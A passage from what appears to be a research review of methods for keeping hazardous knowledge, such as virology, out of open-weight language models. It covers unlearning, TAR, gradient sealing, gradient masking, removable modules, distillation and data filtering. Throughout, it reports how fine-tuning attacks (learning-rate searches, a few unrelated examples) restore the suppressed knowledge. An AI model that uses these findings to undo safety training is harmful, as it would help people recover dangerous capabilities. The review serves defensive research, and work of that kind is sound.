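The objectives above describe the model on the day of release, but an attacker will change it afterwards. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called TAR that brings the attacker into the training. It treats the problem as a game between two players:

```
min over θ  [ max over attacks A:  harmful ability of A(θ) ],   keeping L_retain(θ) small
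```

The attacker picks the fine-tuning run A that maximizes the model's harmful ability. The defender picks weights θ that keep that ability low even after the best attack. Henderson and colleagues had the same aim for their self-destructing models.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum, because there are endless ways to fine-tune a model, so TAR uses a sample of attacks instead. During training, the defender repeatedly fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model on harmful material for up to 64 steps, checks the copy at each step, and adjusts the original weights so that future copies will do worse. By TAR's measure, a copy does worst when it gives every possible next token equal probability, which makes it useless on the subject.

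In its developers' own test, TAR withstood 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on biosecurity text, more than 15 times the length of any attack it had trained against. Lengthening the simulated attacks used in training from 8 to 64 steps also increased resistance, which suggested that developers could get more protection by using more computation. But as Casper and colleagues point out, TAR and similar methods each train against a narrow class of attacks, and a real attacker can choose one outside that class.

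### Testing whether a fact is gone

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that distinguishes removal from suppression.

Under a strict definition, unlearning removes a fact only if nobody could work it out from the weights by any method. Suppose the World Health Organization dates from 1948 in our world and from 1949 in a second world. A developer in each world trains the same model on that world's text, then unlearns the date. If unlearning removes the date, the two sets of weights don't differ in any way that depends on it. In technical terms, the mutual information between the weights and the date is zero.

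This can't be measured directly, so Deeb and Roger simulate an attacker. The developer unlearns a list of facts chosen so that knowing some of them doesn't help in guessing the others. The attacker receives 628 of these facts, retrains the model on them, and tests it on another 157. The attacker never supplied those 157 answers, so any that the model gets right, beyond lucky guesses, must have stayed in the weights after unlearning.

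Earlier tests counted how many training steps a model needed to relearn what it had lost. Those counts were hard to interpret because nobody knew how many steps a model that had never learned the material would need. A method that only slowed training could also score as well as one that removed knowledge.

Deeb and Roger tested RMU, gradient ascent combined with a retain term, and a method that trains the model on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. They used dates of twentieth-century events, academic subjects from MMLU, and a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retained material fell by no more than 5%, and unlearned the facts as plain text but tested them as multiple-choice questions. They measured success by the recovery rate:

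```
recovery rate =  accuracy on the 157 facts, unlearned model after retraining
                ──────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
                accuracy on the 157 facts, original model after the same retraining
```

For facts the model had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods, so most of the knowledge had only been hidden. This rate slightly overstates recovery because a model can guess some answers correctly. If the original model scored 60% on a four-option test, a model with no knowledge would score 25% by guessing, which counts as a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, which is still roughly four-fifths of the original model's margin above guessing.

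The team also invented names and birthdays, taught them to a model by fine-tuning, and then unlearned them. These facts were harder to recover than facts from pretraining. Many later papers test their methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors, so their results may overstate how well a method would work on virology that a model learned from thousands of documents.

### Outside tests in 2024 and 2025

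Łucki and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different attack. They took a model that had undergone RMU and fine-tuned it on just ten examples unrelated to the removed subject. This restored most of the hazardous ability, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026). Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model virology, so the model must have kept that knowledge after RMU.

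Qi's and Che's teams tested defences built specifically to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues cite their work, along with that of Łucki's team, as evidence that a defence can resist one kind of tampering and fail against another. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. In tests by outsiders, the most resistant defence that Casper and colleagues knew of lasted several hundred fine-tuning steps, and ordinary unlearning methods usually failed within dozens. The methods that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

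### The 2026 retest

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested nine published methods under the same conditions. They applied each to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and then fine-tuned the result at five different learning rates. (The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.) They counted the steps until the model scored above 60% on WMDP-Bio, stopped after about 510, and repeated each run three times. Every one of the nine methods failed at one or more of the five rates. These are some of the results:

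| Model | Score before the attack | Lowest learning rate | Most effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Llama | 48% | passed 60% in 93 steps | passed 60% in 10 steps |
| RMU | 26% | 56% after 510 steps | passed 60% in 23 steps |
| NPO | 28% | 51% after 510 steps | passed 60% in 40 steps |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 23% | 44% after 510 steps | passed 60% in 50 steps |
| TAR | 29% | 31% after 510 steps | passed 60% in 66 steps |

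At the lowest learning rate, TAR's score rose by less than two points in 510 steps, and a developer who ran only that test might well have released the model. At higher rates, the same model's score passed 60% in 66 steps. None of the attacks in the table doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, so the attacker ended up with a working model.

Part of the gain in these scores probably comes from practice at the test. The unmodified model also went from 48% to over 60% in ten steps, which seems too quick for it to have learned much new biology. Comparing each unlearned model with the unmodified one is therefore more informative. By that measure, the attacker needed between 13 extra steps, for RMU, and 56, for TAR.

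Rosati and colleagues also included the strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*. It lasted longer than any of the unlearned models, taking about 126 steps to pass 60%. The comparison is rough because the filtered model is a different and less knowledgeable model. The result is still much worse than in *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models remained behind after 10,000 steps. The learning rate may explain some of the difference, because at the next lower rate the filtered model had reached only 48% after 510 steps.

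### Why the changes are easy to reverse

Xiao and colleagues offer an explanation for why the knowledge returns so quickly. They recorded the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed the forget set. The activity for each token is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. These points vary a great deal along a few directions, called the dominant components, and only slightly along the many others, called the minor components.

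They found that unlearning mainly moves the model along the dominant components. When they then retrained the model on forgotten material, it moved back along those same components, often undoing more than 90% of the change. Changes along minor components mostly stayed. Under a simplifying assumption that treats training as roughly linear, the fraction of the change along component k that an attacker reverses in T steps is

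```
recovery  ≈  1 − exp( −a · σ_k² · T )
```

where σ_k² is how much the activity varies along that component and a is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time the attacker has reversed 99% of the change along the first, the formula gives less than 5% along the second.

The likely reason is that dominant components reflect what texts on a subject have in common, so retraining on almost any of them moves the model back in the same direction. Minor components carry details of individual texts, and the changes from different texts largely cancel out. This would also explain why an attacker who retrains the model on some of the forgotten facts gets the others back.

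Xiao and colleagues used this idea in Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which removes the dominant components of the model's activity before computing the unlearning objective. They combined it with an earlier method, CIR, which removes the dominant components from each weight update, and then ran Deeb and Roger's test. The table shows accuracy on WMDP-Bio when they started from MLP Breaking, an objective that makes the output of certain layers as unrelated as possible to the original output.

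| Method | After unlearning | After the attack | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.0% | – | 65.1% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 29.1% | 57.5% | 60.3% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

The score in the last row is close to random guessing, and the model has lost almost none of its general knowledge. By Deeb and Roger's criterion, this is much nearer to removal than anything they tested in 2024. Most of the improvement comes from CIR. MCU by itself lowered the score after the attack by only about one point, and it is sensitive to the number of components removed. At the lowest number tested, adding MCU to CIR made the score after the attack seven points worse than with CIR alone.

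The explanation therefore has better support than the new method. Both CIR and MCU avoid the dominant components, which seems to matter most where the weights change. When Xiao and colleagues removed random or middling components in MCU instead of the dominant ones, the model recovered more, as their account predicts, but the differences on WMDP-Bio were only about three points.

Xiao and colleagues tested MCU against retraining on part of the forgotten material and against one attack adapted to their defence. They didn't test it against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) or quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely and can bring suppressed knowledge back. Their main test gives the attacker only some of the facts. Someone with documents covering the whole subject could teach the model the rest directly, and the test doesn't show how long that would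 take. Rosati and colleagues didn't include CIR or MCU in their retest.

### Gradient sealing

Li and colleagues point out a different weakness: the usual objective controls what a model does at release, while an attacker's success depends on how easily further training can change it. A developer who wants to stop later training should therefore interfere with the learning itself.

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would reduce the model's error. In Llama and Qwen models, many of these gradients pass through gates, components that let a signal through or hold it back. When a gate's input is strongly negative, the gate is nearly shut, and small changes to the input barely affect its output. The gradient passing back through the gate is then close to zero, so training hardly changes the weights that feed it.

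Gradient sealing tries to shut the gates that an attacker's training would use. The developer first fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on sample forbidden text and notes which gates open further. The developer then discards the copy, returns to the original model and trains it with three terms:

```
L = L_suppress  +  λ_s · L_seal  +  λ_r · L_retain

L_seal = average over the selected gates of  max(0, u − τ)²
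```

The new term penalises any selected gate whose input u is above a negative threshold τ, and has no effect once u is below τ.

On WMDP-Bio, the sealed model scored 34.1% late in a 150-step attack, compared with 65.4% for an undefended model. But RMU scored 34.8% in the same test, and all eight older methods stayed below 40%. Rosati and colleagues had brought an RMU model above 60% in 40 steps or fewer at four of their five learning rates. The two teams used different models and training texts, so the results aren't directly comparable, but Li and colleagues ran the WMDP attack at only one learning rate, and it was probably too weak to distinguish a strong defence from a poor one.

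Their other experiments used TOFU. They taught models facts about 180 invented authors and then measured how easily an attacker could teach them facts about 20 more. Gradient sealing usually did best or second best among the methods, but the margins were often small. On the largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, it gave almost no protection when the attacker used facts about the 20 authors that the developer hadn't prepared for. After five passes through the data, the sealed model scored 92.9% on a measure of how readily it reproduced the attacker's material, compared with 90.9% for the undefended model. When the attacker used exactly the facts the developer had prepared for, the sealed model scored 45.1%. A real developer wouldn't know the attacker's data in advance, so the 92.9% is the more relevant figure.

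The gates also closed only partway. On the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, sealing reduced the gates' average responsiveness by about 24% on the developer's forbidden text and 23% on the attacker's, but also by 11% on harmless text. With three-quarters of the responsiveness left, an attacker can still train through them. The main experiments covered only ordinary supervised fine-tuning of all the weights. They didn't include a search for the best learning rate against each defence, the test that all nine methods failed in Rosati and colleagues' study.

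### Other methods from 2026

Several more unlearning methods appeared in 2026, and the developers of most of them report that less knowledge returns than with earlier methods. The strength of this evidence depends on which attacks the developers chose to test.

*RepSelect* (2026) has the widest range of tests of these. Its developers compared it with five other methods on five datasets and three models, fine-tuning each model for up to ten passes through the data. They report that it kept its advantage when they varied the attack's learning rate and duration. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt recovered hardly anything, and an attack designed with knowledge of the defence recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning. They conclude that knowing the defence gives an attacker no advantage, but the result could equally mean that they didn't find a good informed attack.

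*Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a second stage after RMU. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, this stage reduced recovery of the forgotten knowledge both when an attacker trained on the forgotten subject and when a user trained on ordinary instructions. The tests included fine-tuning all the weights. Recovery rose when the attacker had more of the target data. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes how the developer computes each weight update. This reduced recovery for every objective tested, but the attacker had only a tenth of the forget set, so the experiment doesn't show how much an attacker with the rest of it could recover.

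*BLADE* (2026) shows that a good unlearning result at release can mean little. On TOFU questions it had the best combined score for forgetting the target and keeping everything else, 0.97 out of 1 against 0.83 for the runner-up. The paper acknowledges that both methods did worse after a single pass of fine-tuning on the forget set.

Two papers on evaluation explain why such comparisons are hard to interpret. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the attacker's data, learning rate and optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into updates). A model could seem robust when the attacker had only retained material, but reproduce most of the forgotten content when the attacker also had some of that content. Three of the five optimiser settings recovered so little that an ineffective defence could pass all three. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applies the same small attack, at most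 500 steps on 50 documents, to every model. This allows a fair ranking, but according to the paper, a stronger attack would recover more from every model. A developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know how it would perform against that stronger attack.

### Is post-training itself the problem?

One reading of this record is that nobody can reliably remove knowledge from a finished model. Unlearning starts with a model that knows the subject, and a short round of it moves the weights only a short distance, which an attacker then has to reverse. Rosati and colleagues note that pretrained weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks, and that attempts to increase the distance have failed. They also prove that if a defence works only by slowing training, an attacker who understands it can restore the speed by adding layers to the model.

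The retain term makes the knowledge easier to relearn. A developer who wants to keep general biology has to keep the concepts that dangerous virology builds on, so relearning virology means filling in details. Shankar and colleagues reviewed work up to the middle of 2026 and concluded that no method in the three families they studied makes a model equivalent to one that never saw the forget set, which is the standard they think hazardous knowledge requires. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods applied after training may have fundamental limits.

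The opposing view is that researchers have tried too little and their methods are still crude. Li and colleagues unlearned WMDP material in 80 updates, probably too few to thoroughly erase what a model had absorbed over trillions of tokens. Casper and colleagues suggest running tamper-resistant training for much longer, starting it during pretraining, simulating a wider variety of attacks, and studying filtered models to learn how a model's internals look when it lacks the knowledge. TAR became more resistant as its simulated attacks grew longer, though its developers stopped at 64 steps. The best evidence that algorithms matter comes from CIR, which used a different rule for updating the weights and cut the score after the attack from 58.8% to 29.7%, on the same model and with the same objective.

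Robust unlearning is not impossible in principle, because filtered models show that weights can combine good general ability with ignorance of a chosen subject. A developer could in theory reach such weights from a trained model. Nobody knows whether this can be done for less than the cost of pretraining again, and avoiding that cost is the main reason to use unlearning.

The evidence counts heavily against the methods that developers could have used up to 2025, but it doesn't settle whether the whole approach must fail. Hiding knowledge is clearly easier than removing it, and most objectives reward a model equally for either. But models treated with CIR and MCU scored close to random guessing in a test designed to expose hidden knowledge, which would be hard to explain if there were a fundamental barrier. The most useful next experiment would be to run Rosati and colleagues' search over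 learning rates on those two methods and on a filtered model of the same size and general ability. If the unlearned models regained the knowledge in a few dozen steps and the filtered one didn't, the case against unlearning after training would be much stronger.

A developer who followed the advice to spend more and start earlier would gradually stop doing unlearning in the usual sense. Glarou and Jaggi's DETER, for instance, suppresses knowledge during training. Other researchers train a fresh network on the outputs of an unlearned one, so the final weights never held the knowledge.

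## Confining or suppressing knowledge during training

Filters can miss dangerous documents, and unlearning starts only after the model has learned the dangerous material. Some researchers instead intervene during training. They train the model on the dangerous text but restrict which weights it can change, or they periodically use the text to train the model away from the subject. Others start with a model that has undergone unlearning and train a new one to copy its outputs.

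### Giving a subject its own weights

In ordinary training, every document can adjust every weight, so knowledge of a subject such as virology spreads across the network. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues reserved part of the network for a chosen subject and stopped documents on that subject from changing most of the rest. The developer deletes the reserved part before release. Developers choose this part by intuition and trial, much as they design the network itself, and it has to be big enough to learn the subject.

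Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a stricter version called selective gradient masking. A language model is a stack of blocks. Each block contains attention heads, which carry information between words, and feed-forward units, which seem to hold much of the model's factual knowledge. In their largest experiment, the team reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in every block. What happened to a document then depended on its label:

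| Label | Weights the model uses | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden subject | All | Reserved only |
| Harmless | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| No label | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The model has already been trained to work without them on the harmless documents, so it loses little beyond the knowledge they held.

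If the classifier misses a virology paper, a filter would let that paper train the whole model. Under masking, the unlabelled paper could also change any weight, but it mostly changes the reserved ones. This effect, which researchers call absorption, occurs because the labelled papers have already made those weights the part of the network that responds to virology, so they receive most of the correction when the model trains on the missed paper.

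Shilov and colleagues measured absorption by trying to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English and only 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all 144 million tokens. The leak also shrank as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Spanish is an easy case, though, because it shares few words with English, while virology shares most of its concepts with the rest of biology.

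In a more realistic second experiment, they tried to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, using Wikipedia's automatic topic labels. They compared masking with a narrow filter, which dropped the biology articles, and a broad one, which also dropped medicine, chemistry and the environment. They measured each setback as the percentage cut in training that would leave an ordinary model equally good at predicting the text. All three methods set the model back by at least 95% on biology. Masking set it back by 38% on the neighbouring subjects, compared with 7% for the narrow filter and 67% for the broad one. Masking also set the model back by 5% on culture, geography and history, while the filtered models gained 10% to 15% because they used the freed training time on other articles.

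Shilov and colleagues conclude that masking gives a better trade-off than either filter, since the masked model knew less biology at any given level of other knowledge. But the finished masked model knew only slightly less biology than the model trained with the narrow filter, and much less medicine and chemistry. A developer who wanted to keep medical knowledge might reasonably choose the narrow filter.

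Masking was also no harder to undo than the broad filter. The team retrained each model on a mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. This took 92 million tokens of biology after masking, 92 million after the broad filter, 85 million after the narrow one and 13 million after RMU. The case for masking therefore depends on the data being imperfectly labelled. With perfect labels, filtering would work as well and cost less.

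### Removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026), from a team at AE Studio and Anthropic, takes the idea further. It is probably the "modular" research that Amodei mentioned in his post on open models. The method adds a small module to every block of the model for each sensitive subject. In the main experiment, a virology document always updated the virology module but updated the shared network only half the time. Running the model without a module removes most of what the model learned about that subject.

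Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. When every document had a label, removing modules worked about as well as training separate models on filtered data. When half the labels were missing, the modular model with its modules removed predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. The filtered models did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. Even 60% seems high for a model meant to lack this knowledge, but they suspect that small models predict any text mostly through a general grasp of language, which no filter removes.

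They also trained models of up to 5 billion parameters, far larger than those used to test masking. At every size, the modular model stayed close to the filtered one. As they grew, both fell further behind an ordinary model on the removed subjects and became harder to retrain. However, the attack always used about half a million tokens, a smaller share of the training data for a bigger model. The two largest sizes had only one training run each.

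A removable module protects an open model only if the developer deletes it rather than just switching it off. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, divide knowledge much more finely, giving each of six million Wikipedia articles its own combination of 100 units from a shared pool of 8,000. To make the model forget an article, the operator stops switching on its combination. In a test on the Harry Potter books, this withstood a retraining attack that reversed ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps. But the units are still in the file, and anyone who downloads it could switch them back on. The developer could delete them, but each unit serves about 75,000 articles, so deletion would affect other articles too. This design is better suited to a hosted model whose operator has to honour requests to remove particular sources.

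### Copying the outputs of an unlearned model

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show how little a model's answers reveal about its weights. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. They also trained a network with random starting weights to copy the same outputs, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The two copies behaved alike before fine-tuning, so the difference in learning speed must have come from what was left of the bilingual model's original weights.

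Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher for distillation, since a developer who already had a model ignorant of the dangerous subject would not need to copy it. The student starts with random weights and learns, on ordinary pretraining text, to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The teacher's predictions about the dangerous subject are useless, so the student learns little about it. The knowledge still hidden in the teacher's weights mostly does not transfer, because the student learns to match only the teacher's outputs.

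The student model can only be as good as its teacher. In a test that aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, RMU produced a teacher that still solved 62% of the addition and subtraction problems and 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems. Training the model towards maximum uncertainty instead produced a teacher that solved 80% and 1.3%. The RMU teacher's student resisted retraining less well than the other teacher's student, but better than a model trained with RMU and not distilled.

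Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computation, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it:

```
θ_student = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned  +  α · β · N
```

Here N is a set of random numbers like those that start an ordinary training run, and β sets their size. The student is the unlearned model when α is 0 and a fresh network when α and β are both 1. Training the student on the teacher's outputs then restores the wanted abilities. A higher α makes the student more resistant to retraining but requires a longer repair. At its strongest, this method resisted retraining as well as a new model trained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, because the repair uses unlabelled text.

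Lee and colleagues got a weaker result on Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google. Damage and repair made WMDP knowledge harder to restore by retraining, but lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Some other methods balanced resistance to retraining and general knowledge about as well. The team blames the short repair, which used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data. That may be right, but the 60% to 80% figure comes from small models trained for the purpose, and in the language experiment the unwanted subject made up half of the training text.

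### DETER: suppression throughout pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi also start with a filter, but they use some of the discarded text to push the model away from the subject. Their filter removes the most medical fifth of a collection of educational web pages, measured in tokens. It catches 99% of medical documents, though more than half of the documents it removes aren't medical. Pretraining then alternates between two kinds of update. Leaving out the optimiser's adjustments, they are:

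```
every step:       θ ← θ − η · ∇ loss(θ; filtered text)
every 50 steps:   θ ← θ + c·η · ∇ loss(θ; removed medical text)
```

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, and η is the learning rate. The first line is ordinary training. The second is gradient ascent on the most clearly medical documents, with c set to 5, or 3 for the largest model. Gradient ascent tends to damage other abilities when used on a finished model, but here the ordinary training steps in between keep repairing them.

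Glarou and Jaggi trained each model on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted unseen papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

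DETER's advantage over filtering alone grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in the largest. Most of the benefit seems to come from suppressing the subject during pretraining. Applying gradient ascent to a finished 521-million-parameter filtered model, using the same medical documents, raised the effort needed to recover the knowledge by only 6%, compared with more than thirteenfold during pretraining.

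An optimiser keeps running averages of past gradients, and DETER keeps separate averages for ordinary training and for suppression. When the two shared their averages, the model appeared to know far less medicine at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of the extra suppression disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. Sharing also did much more damage to the model's knowledge of biology. A developer who judged the two versions by their medical knowledge at release would therefore have chosen the worse one.

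The loss of other knowledge was moderate. Glarou and Jaggi measured the probability that the largest models gave to the correct answers to exam questions. On general subjects, the filtered model gave each token of the answer about 97% of the probability that the unfiltered model gave it, and DETER gave about 85%. On biology, the figures were 64% and 55%, so most of the harm to biology came from the filter. On medicine, they were 28% and 2%. DETER's ability to predict ordinary web text hardly changed.

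DETER damaged biology knowledge more in the smallest model, reducing the figure to 36%, compared with 61% for filtering alone. This suggests that suppression becomes more selective as models grow, although the largest model also had the gentler setting, and each model was pretrained only once. Starting suppression 60% of the way through pretraining made the 521-million-parameter model somewhat harder to retrain, but did more damage to its biology knowledge. Restoring the suppressed knowledge then took 16 times as much retraining as undoing filtering alone.

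### Two million tokens or three hundred million

Even with DETER's twentyfold gain, the attack takes little training. Its 2.09 million tokens equal 0.01% of the tokens used in pretraining, and the attacker gets through them in about 50 weight updates. At the speed of the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, which took 17 hours on two chips, this would take about seven minutes. Yet *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering alone held up against an attack using 300 million tokens. The two results must measure different things, because otherwise a filter alone would be more than a hundred times stronger than a similar filter with suppression added.

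| Experiment | Model and pretraining | What counted as recovery | Text needed to undo filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | Predicting PubMed papers as well as an unfiltered model | 0.1 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters, 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia | Predicting biology articles as well as an unfiltered model | 85–92 million tokens |
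| *Deep Ignorance* | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | Matching an unfiltered model on WMDP-Bio questions | More than 300 million tokens |

The biggest difference is probably in what counted as recovery, since a model can get better at predicting medical papers just by picking up their style. Glarou and Jaggi's data suggest that this happened. Their filtered 521-million-parameter model reached the recovery target after 0.12 million tokens, but by then it was slightly worse at medical exam questions than before the attack. DETER's model had regained much of its exam performance by the time it reached the target, but it was still well behind the unfiltered model. The exam scores may understate some real gains, because training on papers also made the models worse at exam questions on other subjects.

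Shilov and colleagues also measured prediction, but undoing the filtering in their models took more than 800 times as much text as in the DETER experiments. Their unfiltered model had trained on Wikipedia articles like those in the test, so an attacker could not easily gain by learning the test's style. In the DETER experiments, the unfiltered model had trained on web pages, and the attacker then trained on PubMed papers, the same kind of text as the test. The size of the updates matters too. Each update in the Wikipedia attack used 260,000 tokens of biology, more than the total that undid filtering in the DETER experiments. Glarou and Jaggi used about 41,000 tokens per update and also searched for the learning rate that worked fastest against each model.

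The subjects also differ. Training on almost any medical paper helps a model predict other medical papers. The questions in WMDP-Bio are about narrow points of virology that may each appear in only a few papers, so an attacker probably has to train the model on many papers to cover the whole test.

Finally, an attacker has to reach a higher standard when the model is larger and was trained for longer. One could adjust for this by dividing the attacker's tokens by the pretraining tokens, which gives 0.01% for DETER and at least 0.05% for *Deep Ignorance* and shrinks the gap from more than a hundredfold to about fivefold. But the attacker's work depends on the absolute number of tokens, and in the DETER experiments the number needed to undo filtering didn't grow with the amount of pretraining.

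The ratios within each experiment are therefore more informative than the totals. DETER was clearly harder to undo than filtering under the same attack, but the ratio of twenty is the result most favorable to it. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on the largest models to about 16 million tokens. By the end, the DETER model still scored lower on medical exam questions than the document-filtered model, but about the same as the token-filtered one. It would be fairer to compare exam scores at several fine-tuning budgets with those of an unfiltered model after the same fine-tuning, much as Deeb and Roger did for unlearning.

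### What a frontier developer could afford

DETER adds about 2% to pretraining computation and needs 33% to 50% more memory to store the optimiser's extra averages. Selective gradient masking imposes a penalty equivalent to 5% or 6% of the computation. The modular method needs no more computation than training an ordinary model, but each module makes the feed-forward layers about a tenth larger. A company that can afford a frontier training run could afford any of these methods.

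Roland and colleagues report a fivefold saving relative to training five filtered models for five groups of users. A developer who wants to publish only one model would train only one filtered model, so there would be no saving. Part of the saving returns if the developer also wants to sell a complete version and can get both from a single run. However, Shilov and colleagues found a trade-off between the two versions. The masking settings that removed biology best also left the complete model poor at biology, 85% behind an ordinary model in training terms. With looser settings, the complete model was 30% behind, and the version for release was 88% behind.

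Choosing the settings is probably the greater difficulty. In the DETER experiments, excessive suppression damaged general ability and gave little extra resistance, and the largest model needed a different strength from the others. The modular method had an anomalous result on retained virology at 5 billion parameters, which Roland and colleagues attribute to a setting that behaved differently at that size. Researchers can repeat a small training run until they find good values, but a company can't do that with its largest model. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the later training that turns a model into an assistant would weaken the separation, and concede that developers may not want the added complexity.

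Distillation is much more expensive, and few companies would pay even 60% to 80% of the cost of retraining just to make an open model safer. But developers already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. A company that planned to publish one of these smaller models could first unlearn the dangerous subject in the large model, at little extra cost. This would also work for a model that has already finished pretraining, when it is too late for masking, modules or DETER.

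## Filtered biological models and the cost of restoring what was removed

Developers also filter the training data of models that work with biological sequences instead of text. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and because there are only about 20 common kinds, biologists can write the chain as a string of letters. A protein language model learns by filling in letters hidden in millions of these strings. Genome models do something similar with the four letters of DNA. To guess the letters well, a model has to pick up patterns in how proteins fold and which changes they tolerate, and researchers use those patterns to design new molecules and develop drugs. The same patterns in viruses could help somebody predict which mutations would make a pathogen more dangerous.

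The developers of Evo 2, an open-weight genome model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Their stated aim, quoted in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (Righetti, Lukosiute and Black), was to ensure that the open model "did not disseminate the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses". The developers of ESM3, a protein model, likewise left viral proteins out of its training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that these exclusions made both models noticeably worse at tasks involving viruses. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found documented safeguards of any kind for only 1.4% of biological models that aren't language models.

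Biological sequences are easier to filter than text. Public databases record which organism each sequence comes from, so a developer can exclude viruses by name, without a classifier to work out what each document is about. If filtering can protect any open model, one might expect it to protect a biological one.

### Protein models with and without viruses

The most thorough test of this so far is *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), which AISI published in October 2026. The team pretrained versions of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens. At each size, they compared a model trained on all the data with models trained on filtered data. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives in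 other organisms, 4.8% of the database entries. The next removed only the viral proteins. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the entries. For the largest models, the team tested only the two broadest filters.

The team measured three abilities. The first and simplest is filling in hidden amino acids, the task the models train on. The second is ranking mutations by how well the altered protein should work. The researchers score this ranking by its correlation with laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. The third is contact prediction, which means working out which distant parts of the chain touch once the protein has folded.

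Filtering damaged all three abilities on viral proteins but did little or no harm to them on other proteins. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter raised the model's error on hidden viral amino acids by 0.161 nats (a logarithmic unit), so the filtered model typically gave the right amino acid a probability about 15% lower than the unfiltered model did. On non-viral proteins, the corresponding change was below 1% at every model size.

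The damage grew with the size of the model, most clearly for mutations. Between the smallest model and the largest, the unfiltered model's correlation with the laboratory measurements rose by 0.196 on viral proteins, while the correlation of the model trained without viral proteins rose by only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, the two improved almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231. The filtered model still improves on viral proteins as it grows, but it falls behind because the unfiltered model has viral data to learn from and a larger model learns more from that data. In contact prediction, the loss on viral proteins also grew, from 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters to 2.8 points at 3 billion.

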